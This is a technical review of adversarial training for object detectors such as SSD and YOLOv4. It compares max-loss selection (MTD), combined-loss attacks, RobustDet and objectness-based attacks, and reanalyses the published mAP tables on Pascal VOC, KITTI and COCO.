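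Dong and colleagues tested this by training the robust detector a little further on one batch of images and recording how the loss changed on another. When both batches were clean, the loss fell for most images, as expected. Training on clean images raised the loss on most adversarial images, and training on adversarial images raised the loss on most clean images. The second effect was larger. This test measures the actual effect of training, including what an inner product leaves out. They didn't report the same test between classification-attacked and localization-attacked images, which would have been strong evidence on whether the two attacks conflict.

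They also compared weight gradients directly. For two gradients $g_1$ and $g_2$, they define the entanglement ratio

$$R = \frac{g_1 \cdot g_2}{\|g_2\|^2},$$

with the clean image's gradient as $g_1$ and the adversarial image's as $g_2$. The ratio equals the cosine of the angle between them times $\|g_1\|/\|g_2\|$, so it depends on the relative lengths as well as the angle. With a cosine of 0.2, for example, it is 0.05 if the adversarial gradient is four times as long as the clean one and 0.8 if it is a quarter as long. Only the sign says whether the gradients help or hinder each other.

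Dong and colleagues computed the ratio separately for different convolutional layers. In the adversarially trained SSD, the ratio was generally quite high, but some values in the first few layers were negative. They interpreted these as completely opposite update directions, although a negative ratio means only that the angle between them is greater than 90 degrees.

They count high positive ratios as interference too. They argue that a robust detector should already have learned the features that clean and adversarial images share, so the remaining gradients should reflect only what is specific to each kind of image and be nearly perpendicular. This is reasonable for a fully trained network, but a positive ratio still means that a small step on one image lowers the loss on the other. High positive ratios are therefore hard to reconcile with the loss-change test, in which learning one kind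 of image raised the loss on the other.

A few things could explain the difference. The ratios don't show how much each layer contributes to the total, so a few early layers with long gradients could outweigh many later ones. Curvature could matter as well. After a step of size $\eta$ along $g_2$, the loss whose gradient is $g_1$ changes by about

$$-\eta\, g_1 \cdot g_2 + \tfrac{1}{2}\eta^2\, g_2^\top H g_2,$$

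where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of that loss. If $g_1 \cdot g_2 = 1$, $\eta = 0.1$ and $g_2^\top H g_2 = 30$, the first term is −0.1 and the second +0.15, so the loss rises even though the gradients agree.

Such measurements also depend on how far training had gone. If a network has finished training on the sum of two losses, the average gradient of the sum is zero, so the average gradients of the two losses are exactly opposite unless both are zero. This happens with any two losses that don't reach their minimum at the same weights. Negative products late in training therefore show that some compromise exists, but they give little indication of how much it reduces accuracy.

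### Whether classification suffers more

Dong and colleagues also conclude that the conflict between clean and adversarial images is greater for classification than for localization. They show example detections in which the robust SSD's boxes stay more accurate than its labels. They report that the classification attack raises the classification loss far more than the localization attack raises the localization loss.

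Comparing the two losses gives only weak evidence because they have different units. A rise of 1 in cross-entropy takes the probability of the correct class from 0.9 to about 0.33. A rise of 1 in smooth L1 reflects an error in box coordinates, and there is no natural way to convert one into the other. Background boxes also add only to the classification loss. Even if classification is more vulnerable to attack, the cause may not be a conflict between clean and adversarial images. Measuring the entanglement ratio separately for the classification and localization losses would test the claim directly.

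### Different kernels for different images

Dong and colleagues' remedy, RobustDet, uses partly different weights for clean and adversarial images. A small network called the discriminator takes the image as input and outputs a set of coefficients $\pi_1, \dots, \pi_M$. Certain convolutional layers in the detector each hold $M$ kernels $\theta_i$ and use their weighted sum, $\sum_i \pi_i \theta_i$. An extra loss trains the discriminator to output similar coefficients for two clean images or two adversarial images, and different coefficients for one of each.

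This reduces the inner product almost by construction. Let $g$ and $g'$ be the gradients of a layer's combined kernel on a clean and an adversarial image. The gradient for the $i$-th kernel is $\pi_i g$ on the first image and $\pi'_i g'$ on the second, so the product over all kernels is

$$\Big(\sum_i \pi_i \pi'_i\Big)\, g \cdot g'.$$

With two kernels, weights of (0.9, 0.1) for the clean image and (0.1, 0.9) for the adversarial one reduce the cosine between their gradients to about 22 percent of its former value. Dong and colleagues found nearly perpendicular gradients in RobustDet, and training on one kind of image changed the average loss on the other by less than 0.1. Both results show that the discriminator separates the two kinds of image, but a detector could have perpendicular gradients and still be easy to attack.

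RobustDet scored 75.4 mAP on clean images, 41.5 under the classification attack and 45.2 under the localization attack, but these scores did not hold up when other researchers changed the attack's step size. If they had, they would suggest that the conflict between clean and adversarial images matters more than the conflict between the two attacks, because RobustDet's extra loss separates adversarial images from clean ones but does not separate the two attacks from each other.

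### The effect of the attack budget

An image classifier shows how much clean and adversarial images clash over classification alone. Xue, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Conflict-Aware Adversarial Training*, compared the weight gradients of the two kinds of image, $g_{\text{clean}}$ and $g_{\text{adv}}$, using the measure

$$\mu = \|g_{\text{clean}}\|\,\|g_{\text{adv}}\|\,(1-\cos),$$

where the cosine is that of the angle between them. They prove that $\mu$ is at most proportional to $\epsilon^2$ when the budget $\epsilon$ limits the overall length of the perturbation. When the budget limits each pixel, the bound is proportional to $d^2\epsilon^2$, where $d$ is the number of pixel values.

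The first bound is easy to understand. Expanding the squares shows that

$$\mu = \tfrac{1}{2}\|g_{\text{clean}} - g_{\text{adv}}\|^2 - \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\|g_{\text{clean}}\| - \|g_{\text{adv}}\|\big)^2,$$

so $\mu$ can't exceed half the squared distance between the gradients. If moving the image by a distance $\epsilon$ changes the weight gradient by at most $s\epsilon$, for some constant $s$, then $\mu$ is at most $s^2\epsilon^2/2$. The same reasoning applies to a detector under two attacks. The images $x_C$ and $x_L$ are at most $2\epsilon$ apart, so the corresponding bound for their total gradients is $2s^2\epsilon^2$. Larger budgets leave more room for a conflict, but an upper bound doesn't prove that the conflict grows.

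Xue and colleagues trained a logistic regression to tell handwritten ones from twos, a model simple enough that they could compute the worst perturbation exactly. As they raised the perturbation budget from 0.05 to 0.3, $\mu$ grew almost quadratically and accuracy fell on both clean and adversarial images. If the pixels run from 0 to 1, as is usual, even the smallest budget is about 13 on the scale from 0 to 255, more than the 8 used in most detection studies. They also found nonzero $\mu$ under several attacks in larger networks trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two collections of small photographs.

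However, $\mu$ is positive whenever the gradients aren't perfectly parallel, so it can be large even when reducing one loss also reduces the other. If the angle stays the same, doubling the length of both gradients quadruples $\mu$. Growth in $\mu$ therefore doesn't show that the inner product turned negative. The results make it plausible that clean and adversarial images conflict even with a single task, so some of the performance a detector loses in adversarial training may be unrelated to localization.

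### The same two tasks without an attack

In an ordinary detector, classification and localization also need to respond differently to small shifts in a candidate box. If a box around a dog moves ten pixels to the right, the class should remain "dog", but the predicted correction should move the box ten pixels further left. Song, Liu and Wang state this difference formally in *Revisiting the Sibling Head in Object Detector*.

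*Decoupled Classification Refinement* (2018) applies the same idea to the backbone. It hypothesises that the localization loss makes a pre-trained backbone's features more sensitive to position, which might harm classification because the backbone has learned to recognise objects wherever they are. The paper suggests that this problem may be mild in weaker backbones such as VGG16 and grow in stronger ones. Most of the SSD experiments on adversarial training use VGG16, so if the hypothesis is right, they would understate the tension in newer detectors.

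Song and colleagues tested where a detector should separate classification from localization. Their baseline Faster R-CNN with a ResNet-50 backbone scored 36.1 on COCO, averaged over IoU thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95. Giving each task its own head raised the score to 37.3. Giving each task its own copy of part of the backbone instead lowered the score to between 20.3 and 22.3, depending on where the split began, even though these detectors had more weights. Separate copies should have helped if the two losses mainly worked against each other in the backbone. They conclude that the tasks should share the backbone's information.

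The size of the drop is hard to interpret. The version that split latest shared the most layers but scored lowest, which is odd if sharing helps. The drop was also much larger at strict thresholds. With the earliest split, the score fell from 58.0 to 46.3 at an IoU of 0.5 and from 38.8 to 16.7 at 0.75. The boxes apparently became much less accurate, perhaps because the localization copy could no longer learn from the classification loss or because the split detectors needed a different training schedule. The gain from separate heads is small but easier to interpret.

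Classification and localization can also make different demands without harming training. *HQOD* (2024) notes that ordinary detectors train the two outputs with separate losses, so a box can receive a high class score and a poor position, or the reverse. *Localize to Classify and Classify to Localize* (2020) allows contradictory labels for the two tasks. If a candidate box has the right class but the wrong position, the method may label it as background for classification and as an object for localization. Training then lowers the box's score while improving its position. The paper reports that the contradictory labels do no harm and make the two outputs agree more.

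### How much of the conflict comes from the attacks

The attacks' contribution to the conflict is the change in the cross-task product as the attack budget rises from zero. Nobody appears to have measured this in a detector, but studies of related systems show how to. *FISHER* (2026), which presents a system for recognising aquatic species, comes close to the zero-budget case. Without using adversarial images, it compares the gradients of classification and segmentation (outlining objects) at the last layer of the shared backbone, and finds signs that classification can interfere with the features that segmentation uses.

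*UniMergeTrack* (2026) tracks objects through video from more than one kind of sensor. Every 20 epochs during training, it fixes the weights, computes each task's gradient for the shared encoder on sampled batches, and records how often the cosine between two tasks' gradients is negative. The same procedure would work for a robust detector with few changes. One could compare $g_{\text{cls}}(x)$ with $g_{\text{loc}}(x)$ on clean images, then $g_{\text{cls}}(x_C)$ with $g_{\text{loc}}(x_L)$ on attacked ones. As a control, one could replace the attacks with random noise of the same size.

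Even frequent negative cosines would be only weak evidence of harm. *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning* (2020), which popularised this definition of conflict, proposes that conflicting gradients do damage when curvature is high and the gradients differ greatly in length. *Scalarization for Multi-Task and Multi-Domain Learning at Scale* (2023) counted negative cosines throughout training in models with several tasks or several kinds of data, and found that they did not correlate well with performance. A developer would have to compare the trained detectors to find out whether keeping the two attacks separate is worth the effort.

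## Training on the stronger of two attacks

In 2019, Zhang and Wang trained several SSD detectors on different attacks and tested them all in the same way. Their own scheme, MTD ("multi-task domain"), uses max-loss selection. It builds one adversarial example against the classification loss and another against the localization loss, then trains on whichever gives the higher total loss. MTD clearly outperformed training on combined-loss attacks, which they attribute to conflicting gradients.

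### One training step

MTD processes images in batches of 32. For each image $x$, the weights stay fixed during the first five steps:

1. Draw a random starting image $\tilde x$ within the attack budget around $x$.
2. Take one FGSM step from $\tilde x$ on the classification loss, which gives $x_C$.
3. Return to $\tilde x$ and take one FGSM step on the localization loss, which gives $x_L$.
4. Compute the total loss, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{cls}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{loc}}$, on both $x_C$ and $x_L$.
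5. Keep the image with the higher total loss.
6. Once every image in the batch has a replacement, update the weights to reduce the average total loss on the replacements.

The clean images themselves play no part in the update.

A full-sized step from a random start doesn't use the whole budget at every pixel. With a budget of 8, a pixel that starts 3 above its original value and moves up by 8 ends at +8 after projection, but one that starts 3 below ends at only +5. If the starting values are spread evenly over the allowed range, the average change is 6.

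MTD keeps whichever of $x_C$ and $x_L$ has the higher total loss, regardless of how high each attack raised the loss it targets. Suppose $x_C$ has a classification loss of 4.0 and a localization loss of 0.5, and $x_L$ has losses of 3.0 and 2.0. The totals are 4.5 and 5.0, so MTD keeps $x_L$, even though the classification attack reached 4.0 on its target loss and the localization attack reached only 2.0.

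Baidu USA's patent document on the method, *Systems and methods for adversarially robust object detection*, describes this rule in two incompatible ways. Its pseudocode compares the total losses, as the paper does, but its prose compares the classification loss on $x_C$ with the localization loss on $x_L$. In the example, the prose version would compare 4.0 with 2.0 and select $x_C$. It would also compare cross-entropy with smooth L1, which have no common unit. The published scores presumably come from the total-loss version, since the paper and the pseudocode agree on it.

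Zhang and Wang argue that MTD prevents the tasks from interfering with each other while generating an adversarial example. This is true of steps 2 and 3, because each follows the gradient of a single loss. But the update in step 6 still adds the weight gradients of both losses on the image that MTD kept. If the classification and localization gradients for the backbone's weights point in opposite directions on that image, selecting the stronger attack does not remove the conflict.

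### The extra passes

An ordinary training step needs one forward and one backward pass. Training with a single FGSM step needs two of each, one pair for the attack and one for the update.

In MTD, both attacks start from the same image, so they can share a forward pass, but each loss needs its own backward pass to the pixels. Comparing the attacks takes two more forward passes, and the update takes one forward and one backward, for a total of four forward and three backward passes. If a forward pass and a backward pass take the same compute, MTD uses 3.5 times as much as ordinary training and 1.75 times as much as FGSM training on one loss. Training with a ten-step PGD attack would take eleven forward and eleven backward passes.

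Zhang and Wang's SSD uses batch normalization, which rescales features by their averages over the batch, so an image's output depends on the other images in its batch. The images that MTD keeps form a new batch, so reusing their comparison results would save a forward pass but give slightly different outputs.

*Robust and Accurate Object Detection via Adversarial Learning* similarly estimates that Det-AdvProp, a later method with the same selection rule, takes about three times as much computation as ordinary training.

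### Scores on Pascal VOC

Zhang and Wang trained each detector from scratch on about 16,000 Pascal VOC photographs and tested it on 4,952 others. All the detectors used SSD with a VGG16 backbone, and the robust ones trained with an attack budget of 8. Besides attacks on each loss, Zhang and Wang tested two published attacks, DAG and RAP, also with a budget of 8. DAG assigns wrong labels to objects and repeatedly alters the image until the detector predicts those labels. RAP was designed to attack the proposal network of two-stage detectors and combines a classification term with a localization term.

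| Training images | Clean | Classification attack | Localization attack | DAG | RAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 72.1 | 1.5 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 6.6 |
| Classification attacks | 46.7 | 21.8 | 32.2 | 28.0 | 43.4 |
| Localization attacks | 51.9 | 23.7 | 26.5 | 17.2 | 43.6 |
| Combined-loss attacks | 38.7 | 18.3 | 27.2 | 26.4 | 40.8 |
| Stronger of the two attacks (MTD) | 48.0 | 29.1 | 31.9 | 28.5 | 44.9 |

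MTD beats combined-loss training in every column, including by 10.8 points under the classification attack and by 9.3 on clean images. Compared with training on classification attacks alone, it gains 7.3 points under the classification attack, but the other four differences are between −0.3 and +1.5. That 7.3-point gain is therefore the main justification for the extra computation a second attack requires.

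The robust detectors perform similarly under RAP, with all scores within 4.1 points of each other. RAP may simply be a poor match for SSD, which has no proposal network.

Zhang and Wang give one score per detector and no repeated runs, but another of their tests suggests how much the scores might vary. When they attacked the MTD detector with images computed on other detectors, it scored between 49.1 and 49.5, slightly above its clean score of 48.0. Such attacks are unlikely to improve a detector's score, so the two sets of scores may come from different training runs. If they do, a difference of about a point means little.

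Zhang and Wang also don't give the number of PGD steps behind the attack scores in this table. In a related experiment they used 1, 10, 20 and 50 steps, according to Baidu USA. Later researchers have disagreed about how many steps MTD uses in training. Chen, Kung and Chen (2021), in *Class-Aware Robust Adversarial Training for Object Detection*, write that the MTD paper leaves out the number. *Adversarially-Aware Robust Object Detector* trains with 20-step PGD and describes this as MTD's setting. Zhang and Wang's published algorithm takes one step per loss.

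*Adversarially-Aware Robust Object Detector* reprints the same numbers, so it does not independently confirm them. Its comparison omits combined-loss training. It also subtracts MTD's clean score from that of its own, stronger SSD, so MTD appears to lose 29.5 points instead of 24.1. It adds a score of 18.2 for MTD under another attack, which balances the classes in an image. Chen and colleagues report exactly that score for their own re-implementation of MTD, so the row apparently mixes results from two different detectors.

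### The crossed result

The detector trained only on the classification attack scores higher under the localization attack than the detector trained only on the localization attack, which in turn scores higher under the classification attack. If training on each attack improved robustness for its own task, each detector should instead score higher than the other under the attack it was trained on.

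Overfitting to one-step attacks is a possible cause, although Zhang and Wang don't propose it. A network trained against a single FGSM step can lower its training loss without becoming robust, by changing its input gradient so that one step in that direction does little damage. A PGD attack with several steps can still succeed. If each detector did this only for the loss that its training attacks targeted, it would be less robust to attacks on that loss than its training loss suggested, and the other detector could be more robust to them.

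Scores at different numbers of steps can test this idea. Zhang and Wang report that both detectors stay "relative stable" from 1 to 50 steps, which rules out a complete collapse but not a milder form of overfitting. Chen and colleagues give exact figures for one and ten steps:

| Trained on | Tested on | One step, Chen and colleagues | Ten steps, Chen and colleagues | Zhang and Wang's table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
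| Classification | Classification | 30.9 | 23.6 | 21.8 |
| Classification | Localization | 34.3 | 33.4 | 32.2 |
| Localization | Classification | 26.3 | 14.6 | 23.7 |
| Localization | Localization | 34.4 | 27.9 | 26.5 |

When the localization attack goes from one step to ten, the localization-trained detector loses 6.5 points and the classification-trained one loses only 0.9. Overfitting to one-step localization attacks would produce this pattern. But the localization-trained detector also loses more when the classification attack goes from one step to ten, 11.7 points compared with 7.3, whereas overfitting to one-step classification attacks would make the classification-trained detector lose more. Overfitting therefore explains at most half of the crossed result.

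The other half may not be real. With ten steps, training on classification attacks is better under both attacks. In three of the four rows, Zhang and Wang's score is 1.2 to 1.8 points below the ten-step score, as one would expect if they had used a few more steps. In the third row, their score of 23.7 is 9.1 points above the ten-step score. It could be a misprint for 13.7, which would fit the pattern.

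This guess depends on where the ten-step scores come from. Chen and colleagues say they re-implemented the detectors because no official code was available, but they also say they present the original results, and they don't mark which scores are which. Their clean scores for these two detectors, 46.7 and 51.9, are identical to Zhang and Wang's, so the rows probably contain original results, perhaps read from Zhang and Wang's chart of scores by number of steps. If the scores come from new runs instead, the large difference could be ordinary variation between two attempts at the same training.

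Zhang and Wang's paper gives mixed evidence on whether 23.7 is a misprint. Its table averages each column over the four robust detectors, and the average for the classification attack is correct only with 23.7, so any mistake must have happened before they computed the averages. But they also write that training on localization attacks leads to less robust detectors, which would be an odd summary if those detectors had done better under one of the two attacks. The DAG scores also support the lower figure. DAG works through the classification loss, and under it the localization-trained detector scores 17.2 while the classification-trained one scores 28.0.

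The result under the localization attack is more secure, because training on classification attacks leads by more than 5 points in both tables. This lead is enough to contradict the idea that training on each attack protects its own task. A simpler explanation is that classification attacks make better training examples for SSD. The localization gradient reverses so easily for well-fitted boxes that a single step on it may often miss the worst perturbation. The localization-trained detector also has the highest clean score of the four robust detectors, which would be expected if its training examples were weaker. A localization attack also damages class scores as well as boxes, so a detector with robust class scores has an advantage under either attack.

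### Why a wider search can't be weaker

Zhang and Wang attribute the poor scores of combined-loss training to conflicts between the gradients of the two losses, but their own formula makes this explanation doubtful.

Let $S_x$ be the set of all images within the budget around $x$. Let $S_{\text{cls}}$ contain the images in $S_x$ with the highest possible classification loss, and let $S_{\text{loc}}$ contain those with the highest possible localization loss. MTD looks for the highest total loss in $S_{\text{cls}}$ and $S_{\text{loc}}$, and combined-loss training looks for it in all of $S_x$. Every image that MTD may choose is also available to the combined-loss attack, so

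$$\max_{\bar x \,\in\, S_{\text{cls}} \cup S_{\text{loc}}} \mathcal{L}(\bar x) \;\le\; \max_{\bar x \,\in\, S_x} \mathcal{L}(\bar x).$$

If both searches were exact, MTD would never train on an image with a higher total loss than the one the combined-loss attack finds, whatever the weights and however badly the gradients conflict.

The earlier four-pixel example shows that max-loss selection can yield a much weaker attack than one on the combined loss. The classification attack raises the total loss by 3.5 and the localization attack raises it by 2.5, so max-loss selection uses the classification attack. The combined-loss attack raises the total by 6.5. The selected image also has a localization loss 3 lower than the original image's, so training on it does little to help the detector place boxes under attack.

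For linear losses, the shortfall can be computed pixel by pixel. Let $a_i$ and $b_i$ be the gradients of the classification and localization losses at pixel $i$, and let the attacker move each pixel up or down by 1. The combined-loss attack raises the total loss by $\sum_i |a_i + b_i|$. The classification attack falls short of this by $2|a_i + b_i|$ at each pixel where $a_i$ and $a_i + b_i$ have opposite signs, because it moves those pixels in the direction that lowers the total loss. In the example, these are the second and fourth pixels, so the shortfall is $2 \times (1 + 0.5) = 3$.

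Selecting one attack can also be weaker than attacking the combined loss when there is no conflict. With the perpendicular gradients from earlier, $(3, 2, 0, 0)$ and $(0, 0, 1, 2)$, MTD gets either a rise of 5 or a rise of 3, but the combined-loss attack gets both.

Something else must therefore explain MTD's higher scores. The inner search may be so inexact that MTD finds the stronger examples in practice, or MTD may benefit from training on easier ones. The choice of test attacks could also matter, because Zhang and Wang's table doesn't test combined-loss training against the combined-loss attack it trains on. A lower worst-case total loss also doesn't guarantee a higher mAP.

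### Inexact search

Both schemes use a single FGSM step, which can lower the loss it is meant to raise when the loss is curved. Suppose an image has one pixel, which the attacker can change by any $\delta$ between −1 and 1, and that this changes the classification loss by $\delta + 4\delta^3$ and the localization loss by $-2\delta$. At $\delta = 0$ the gradients are +1 and −2. Their sum is −1, so the combined-loss attack chooses $\delta = -1$, which lowers the total loss by 3. The classification attack chooses $\delta = 1$, which raises the total loss by 3, the largest possible increase. MTD tries both values and keeps $\delta = 1$ because it gives the higher total loss.

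Smaller steps wouldn't help the combined-loss attack in this case. PGD starting from zero would stop near $\delta = -0.29$, where the total loss has risen by only about 0.19. A random start above +0.29 would help, since the gradient of the total loss leads to the maximum from there.

The advantage in this example comes from trying two images and measuring the total loss of each, and has little to do with keeping the two losses separate. A combined-loss attack could also try two random starts and keep the image with the higher total loss, using nearly the same amount of computation as MTD. Zhang and Wang don't report that comparison.

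### Easier examples

If the network can't fit the strongest available examples, training on them may make it worse on both clean and attacked images. MTD's limited choice of examples could then help by making the training problem easier.

The clean scores offer some support for this. Combined-loss training has the lowest clean score in Zhang and Wang's table, 38.7. *Robust and Accurate Object Detection via Adversarial Learning* gives the opposite account, in which the two gradients partly cancel and leave weak adversarial examples. But training on weak examples should resemble training on clean images, giving a high clean score and little robustness. The low score looks more like the result of training on difficult examples, though the run could also have gone badly, perhaps because the training settings didn't suit it.

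Two tests that Zhang and Wang do not report would help to settle the matter. The first is to compare the total loss of the two methods' images on one fixed detector. If the images that MTD selects have a higher total loss than those from the one-step combined attack, inexact search is a plausible cause. If they have a lower one, MTD is training on easier examples. The second test is to add the combined-loss image to MTD as a third candidate. This can only raise the total loss of the image that MTD keeps at that step, so a worse detector at the end of training would be evidence that milder examples help.

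### Limiting each loss

Chen and colleagues suggest that combined-loss attacks suffer because one loss can grow without limit and dominate the other. Their remedy is to cap each loss, replacing $\mathcal{L}_{\text{cls}}$ with $\min(\mathcal{L}_{\text{cls}}, \beta_{\text{cls}})$ and treating the localization loss in the same way. They compared nine settings of the caps on SSD, all with a budget of 8 and ten PGD steps at test time. Three of them are shown with their re-implementation of MTD:

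| Training | Clean | Classification attack | Localization attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combined loss, no caps | 46.9 | 17.3 | 31.0 |
| Combined loss, both caps at 6 | 43.0 | 21.8 | 33.4 |
| Combined loss, caps at 2 (classification) and 6 (localization) | 52.9 | 22.6 | 30.2 |
| MTD | 46.6 | 22.1 | 35.1 |

Without caps, combined-loss training is 4.8 points behind MTD under the classification attack and 4.1 points behind under the localization attack. With both caps at 6, the gaps shrink to 0.3 and 1.7 points, but the clean score also drops. With caps of 2 and 6, combined-loss training beats MTD on clean images and under the classification attack but trails it by 4.9 points under the localization attack. Much of MTD's advantage therefore seems to depend on how the combined attack balances the losses.

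But a cap can also make the attack switch between the losses during its ten steps. Once a loss exceeds its cap, its gradient becomes zero, and the attack follows the other loss alone. These scores therefore can't separate the effect of balance from the effect of conflict. The training methods also differ, since the combined-loss detectors trained on PGD examples, while MTD used a faster procedure that computes the image and weight gradients together, four times per batch.

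In these experiments, uncapped combined-loss training has a clean score of 46.9, slightly higher than MTD's. Chen and colleagues started from an SSD already trained on clean images, so the low score of 38.7 in Zhang and Wang's table may be due more to their training from scratch than to combined-loss attacks in general. This weakens the evidence that combined-loss examples are too hard to learn from.

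The re-implementation also fails to reproduce MTD's most impressive result. It scores 22.1 under the classification attack, compared with 29.1 in the original, and the detector trained only on classification attacks scores 23.6 in the same table. The faster training procedure may account for some of the difference. The starting weights may also matter. Li and colleagues later trained detectors with MTD and with plain adversarial training, using the same recipe for both, and found that adversarial pre-training of the backbone was vital to robustness.

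### The same rule with a much smaller budget

Det-AdvProp applies max-loss selection with a budget of only 1 and for a different purpose, to make detectors more accurate on clean photographs and on photographs with natural defects such as blur or noise. It trains on clean and adversarial images together and keeps separate batch normalization statistics for each. *Robust and Accurate Object Detection via Adversarial Learning* compares the selection rule with the alternatives on three sizes of EfficientDet, using COCO scores averaged over several IoU thresholds. In each cell the first number is for clean images and the second for corrupted ones:

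| Adversarial images in training | EfficientDet-D3 | EfficientDet-D4 | EfficientDet-D5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.8 / 28.8 | 49.3 / 30.1 | 51.3 / 31.4 |
| Classification attacks | 47.2 / 30.5 | 49.6 / 32.6 | 51.7 / 33.6 |
| Localization attacks | 47.1 / 30.0 | 49.6 / 31.7 | 51.6 / 33.1 |
| Combined-loss attacks | 47.1 / 30.4 | 49.6 / 32.7 | 51.6 / 33.4 |
| Selected by total loss | 47.6 / 30.8 | 49.8 / 32.8 | 51.8 / 33.7 |

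Selection comes first in all six comparisons, but its lead over combined-loss attacks is only 0.1 to 0.5 points. Most of the gain on corrupted images comes from using adversarial images of any kind. The comparisons don't include adversarial attacks at test time, so they give little indication of whether selection makes a detector harder to attack.

The attack budget is so small that the losses should be close to linear over the step, and the paper reports that multi-step attacks gave almost the same results as a single step. If one step already finds nearly the strongest example, images attacked with the combined loss should have a total loss at least about as high as the selected ones. The small advantage of selection, if it isn't chance, would then come from training on easier examples.

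## Training on attacks against the objectness score

Max-loss selection always leaves one attack out, which Choi and Tian argue is a serious weakness for street scenes. In their t-SNE plot for YOLOv4, the classification and localization attacks lie far apart, so they expect a detector trained on one to remain vulnerable to the other, perhaps even more vulnerable than before. The objectness attacks lie between the two groups. Choi and Tian therefore propose attacking the objectness loss, both to make detectors fail and to train them.

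### What an objectness attack does

YOLOv4 predicts an objectness score $C$ between 0 and 1 for every candidate box. If the box contains an object, its objectness loss is $-\log C$. If the box is background, the loss is $-\log(1-C)$, and a weight $\lambda$ between 0 and 1 keeps the many background boxes from dominating:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{obj}} = -\sum_{\text{objects}} \log C_k \;-\; \lambda \sum_{\text{background}} \log(1-C_k).$$

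An attacker who raises this loss lowers the scores of real objects and raises the scores of empty boxes, so the detector can miss real cars and report nonexistent ones. In Choi and Tian's example images, the objectness attack mostly produced false detections, and far more of them than the other two attacks did.

They tested the attacks on a YOLOv4 trained on clean images. KITTI has three classes (car, cyclist and pedestrian) and 7,481 labelled images, which they divided equally between training and validation. COCO_traffic has 71,536 training images and 3,028 test images. The table shows how many mAP points each attack removed with a budget of 8. The clean scores were 80.10 on KITTI and 66.10 on COCO_traffic. PGD took ten steps.

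| Attack | KITTI, FGSM | KITTI, PGD | COCO_traffic, FGSM | COCO_traffic, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Localization | 10.44 | 10.66 | 3.30 | 3.24 |
| Classification | 9.65 | 9.59 | 3.22 | 3.58 |
| Combined-loss | 22.04 | 55.48 | 12.33 | 46.88 |
| Objectness | 27.31 | 55.83 | 12.45 | 47.08 |

Even with a budget of 2, the objectness attack using PGD removes 42.64 points on KITTI, compared with 1.22 for the localization attack and 0.87 for the classification attack.

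Choi and Tian summarise the objectness attack's advantage as 45.17 percent on KITTI and 43.50 percent on COCO_traffic, but these figures are differences in mAP points from the stronger of the two other single-loss attacks. With PGD, its advantage over an ordinary attack on YOLOv4's total loss, which already includes objectness, is only 0.35 points on KITTI and 0.20 on COCO_traffic. With a single-step attack on KITTI, the advantage is 5.27 points. Choi and Tian don't test an attack on the sum of the classification and localization losses without objectness.

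The near tie under PGD suggests that the objectness gradient dominates the combined attack.

### Why the other two attacks are so weak

The classification attack reduced the mAP of Zhang and Wang's undefended SSD detector to 1.5, but it lowers YOLOv4's mAP by less than ten points. The two detectors score boxes differently, which explains much of this difference.

YOLOv4 multiplies a box's objectness by its class probability to get the final score. Suppose an empty patch of road has an objectness of 0.02 and a "car" probability of 0.9, for a score of 0.018. Even if an attacker raises the class probability to 1, the score only rises to 0.02. Raising the objectness to 0.7 instead gives a score of 0.63, and the detector reports a car that isn't there. YOLOv4's classification loss, unlike SSD's, also leaves out background boxes, so a classification attack doesn't directly target them.

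The classification attack on YOLOv4 also does fairly little harm to detections of real objects. If a car has an objectness of 0.95 and the attack halves its class probability from 0.98 to 0.49, its score falls from 0.93 to 0.47. The car stays on the ranked list of detections, and average precision drops only if false detections now rank above it. To get the car mislabeled, an attacker has to make it look like a cyclist or a pedestrian, the closest other classes in KITTI.

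The scoring rule doesn't explain the results of the localization attack. SSD's localization loss has no background terms either, yet attacking that loss reduced SSD to 0.0. One possible reason is that YOLOv4 keeps the centre of each predicted box in or near its own grid cell, whereas SSD can move a box any distance. The experiments also used different datasets and training. Zhang and Wang trained SSD from scratch, while Choi and Tian started from a backbone pre-trained on COCO. None of these studies attacked both detectors under the same conditions, so each of these differences may contribute to the contrast.

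Taking more steps barely strengthens the classification and localization attacks. On KITTI, going from one step to ten changes their damage by less than a quarter of a point, while the damage from the objectness attack doubles. Ten small steps normally raise the target loss more than one large step. If they did with these two attacks, the extra loss caused almost no extra failed detections. Part of the ten-point damage might not depend on the direction of the perturbation.

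These results weaken the argument from the t-SNE plot. Choi and Tian suggest that objectness attacks work so well because they lie between classification and localization attacks and can harm both tasks at once. But an attack that corrupts only objectness would also sharply reduce mAP, because no detection can score well without high objectness. The drop in mAP therefore doesn't show that the objectness gradient agrees with the classification and localization gradients. One could test that by measuring how much an objectness attack raises the classification and localization losses on the boxes that contain objects.

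### Choosing among three attacks

Choi and Tian's training scheme extends MTD's selection rule from two attacks to three. For each image in a batch:

1. Build one adversarial example against the objectness loss, one against the localization loss and one against the classification loss, each with a single FGSM step.
2. Compute the detector's total loss on all three examples.
3. Keep the example with the highest total loss.
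4. Update the weights to reduce the total loss on the clean image plus the total loss on the example from step 3.

The training budget is 4. Counting passes, the third attack and the clean image raise the compute to 5.5 times that of ordinary training, compared with 3.5 times for MTD.

With a third candidate, the selected example has a total loss at least as high as the example MTD would select from the same starting point. The combined-loss attack isn't among the candidates.

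Step 4 also differs from MTD, which trains only on the adversarial images. Any difference in robustness between the two schemes could therefore come from the objectness attack or from the clean images. Adding clean images to MTD would separate the two effects.

### Scores after training

Choi and Tian trained one YOLOv4 model per scheme on each dataset and attacked each model with ten PGD steps and a perturbation budget of 4. The table gives mAP under the objectness attack and the combined-loss attack.

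| Training images | KITTI, objectness | KITTI, combined | COCO_traffic, objectness | COCO_traffic, combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 28.43 | 28.63 | 22.17 | 22.29 |
| Stronger of two attacks (MTD) | 36.13 | 35.94 | 33.26 | 33.20 |
| Localization attacks | 37.86 | 37.61 | 33.23 | 32.10 |
| Classification attacks | 39.29 | 39.70 | 31.71 | 31.58 |
| Combined-loss attacks | 39.65 | 40.65 | 34.58 | 33.44 |
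| Strongest of three attacks | 42.26 | 41.86 | 34.77 | 33.61 |
| Objectness attacks | 49.43 | 48.83 | 33.30 | 32.69 |

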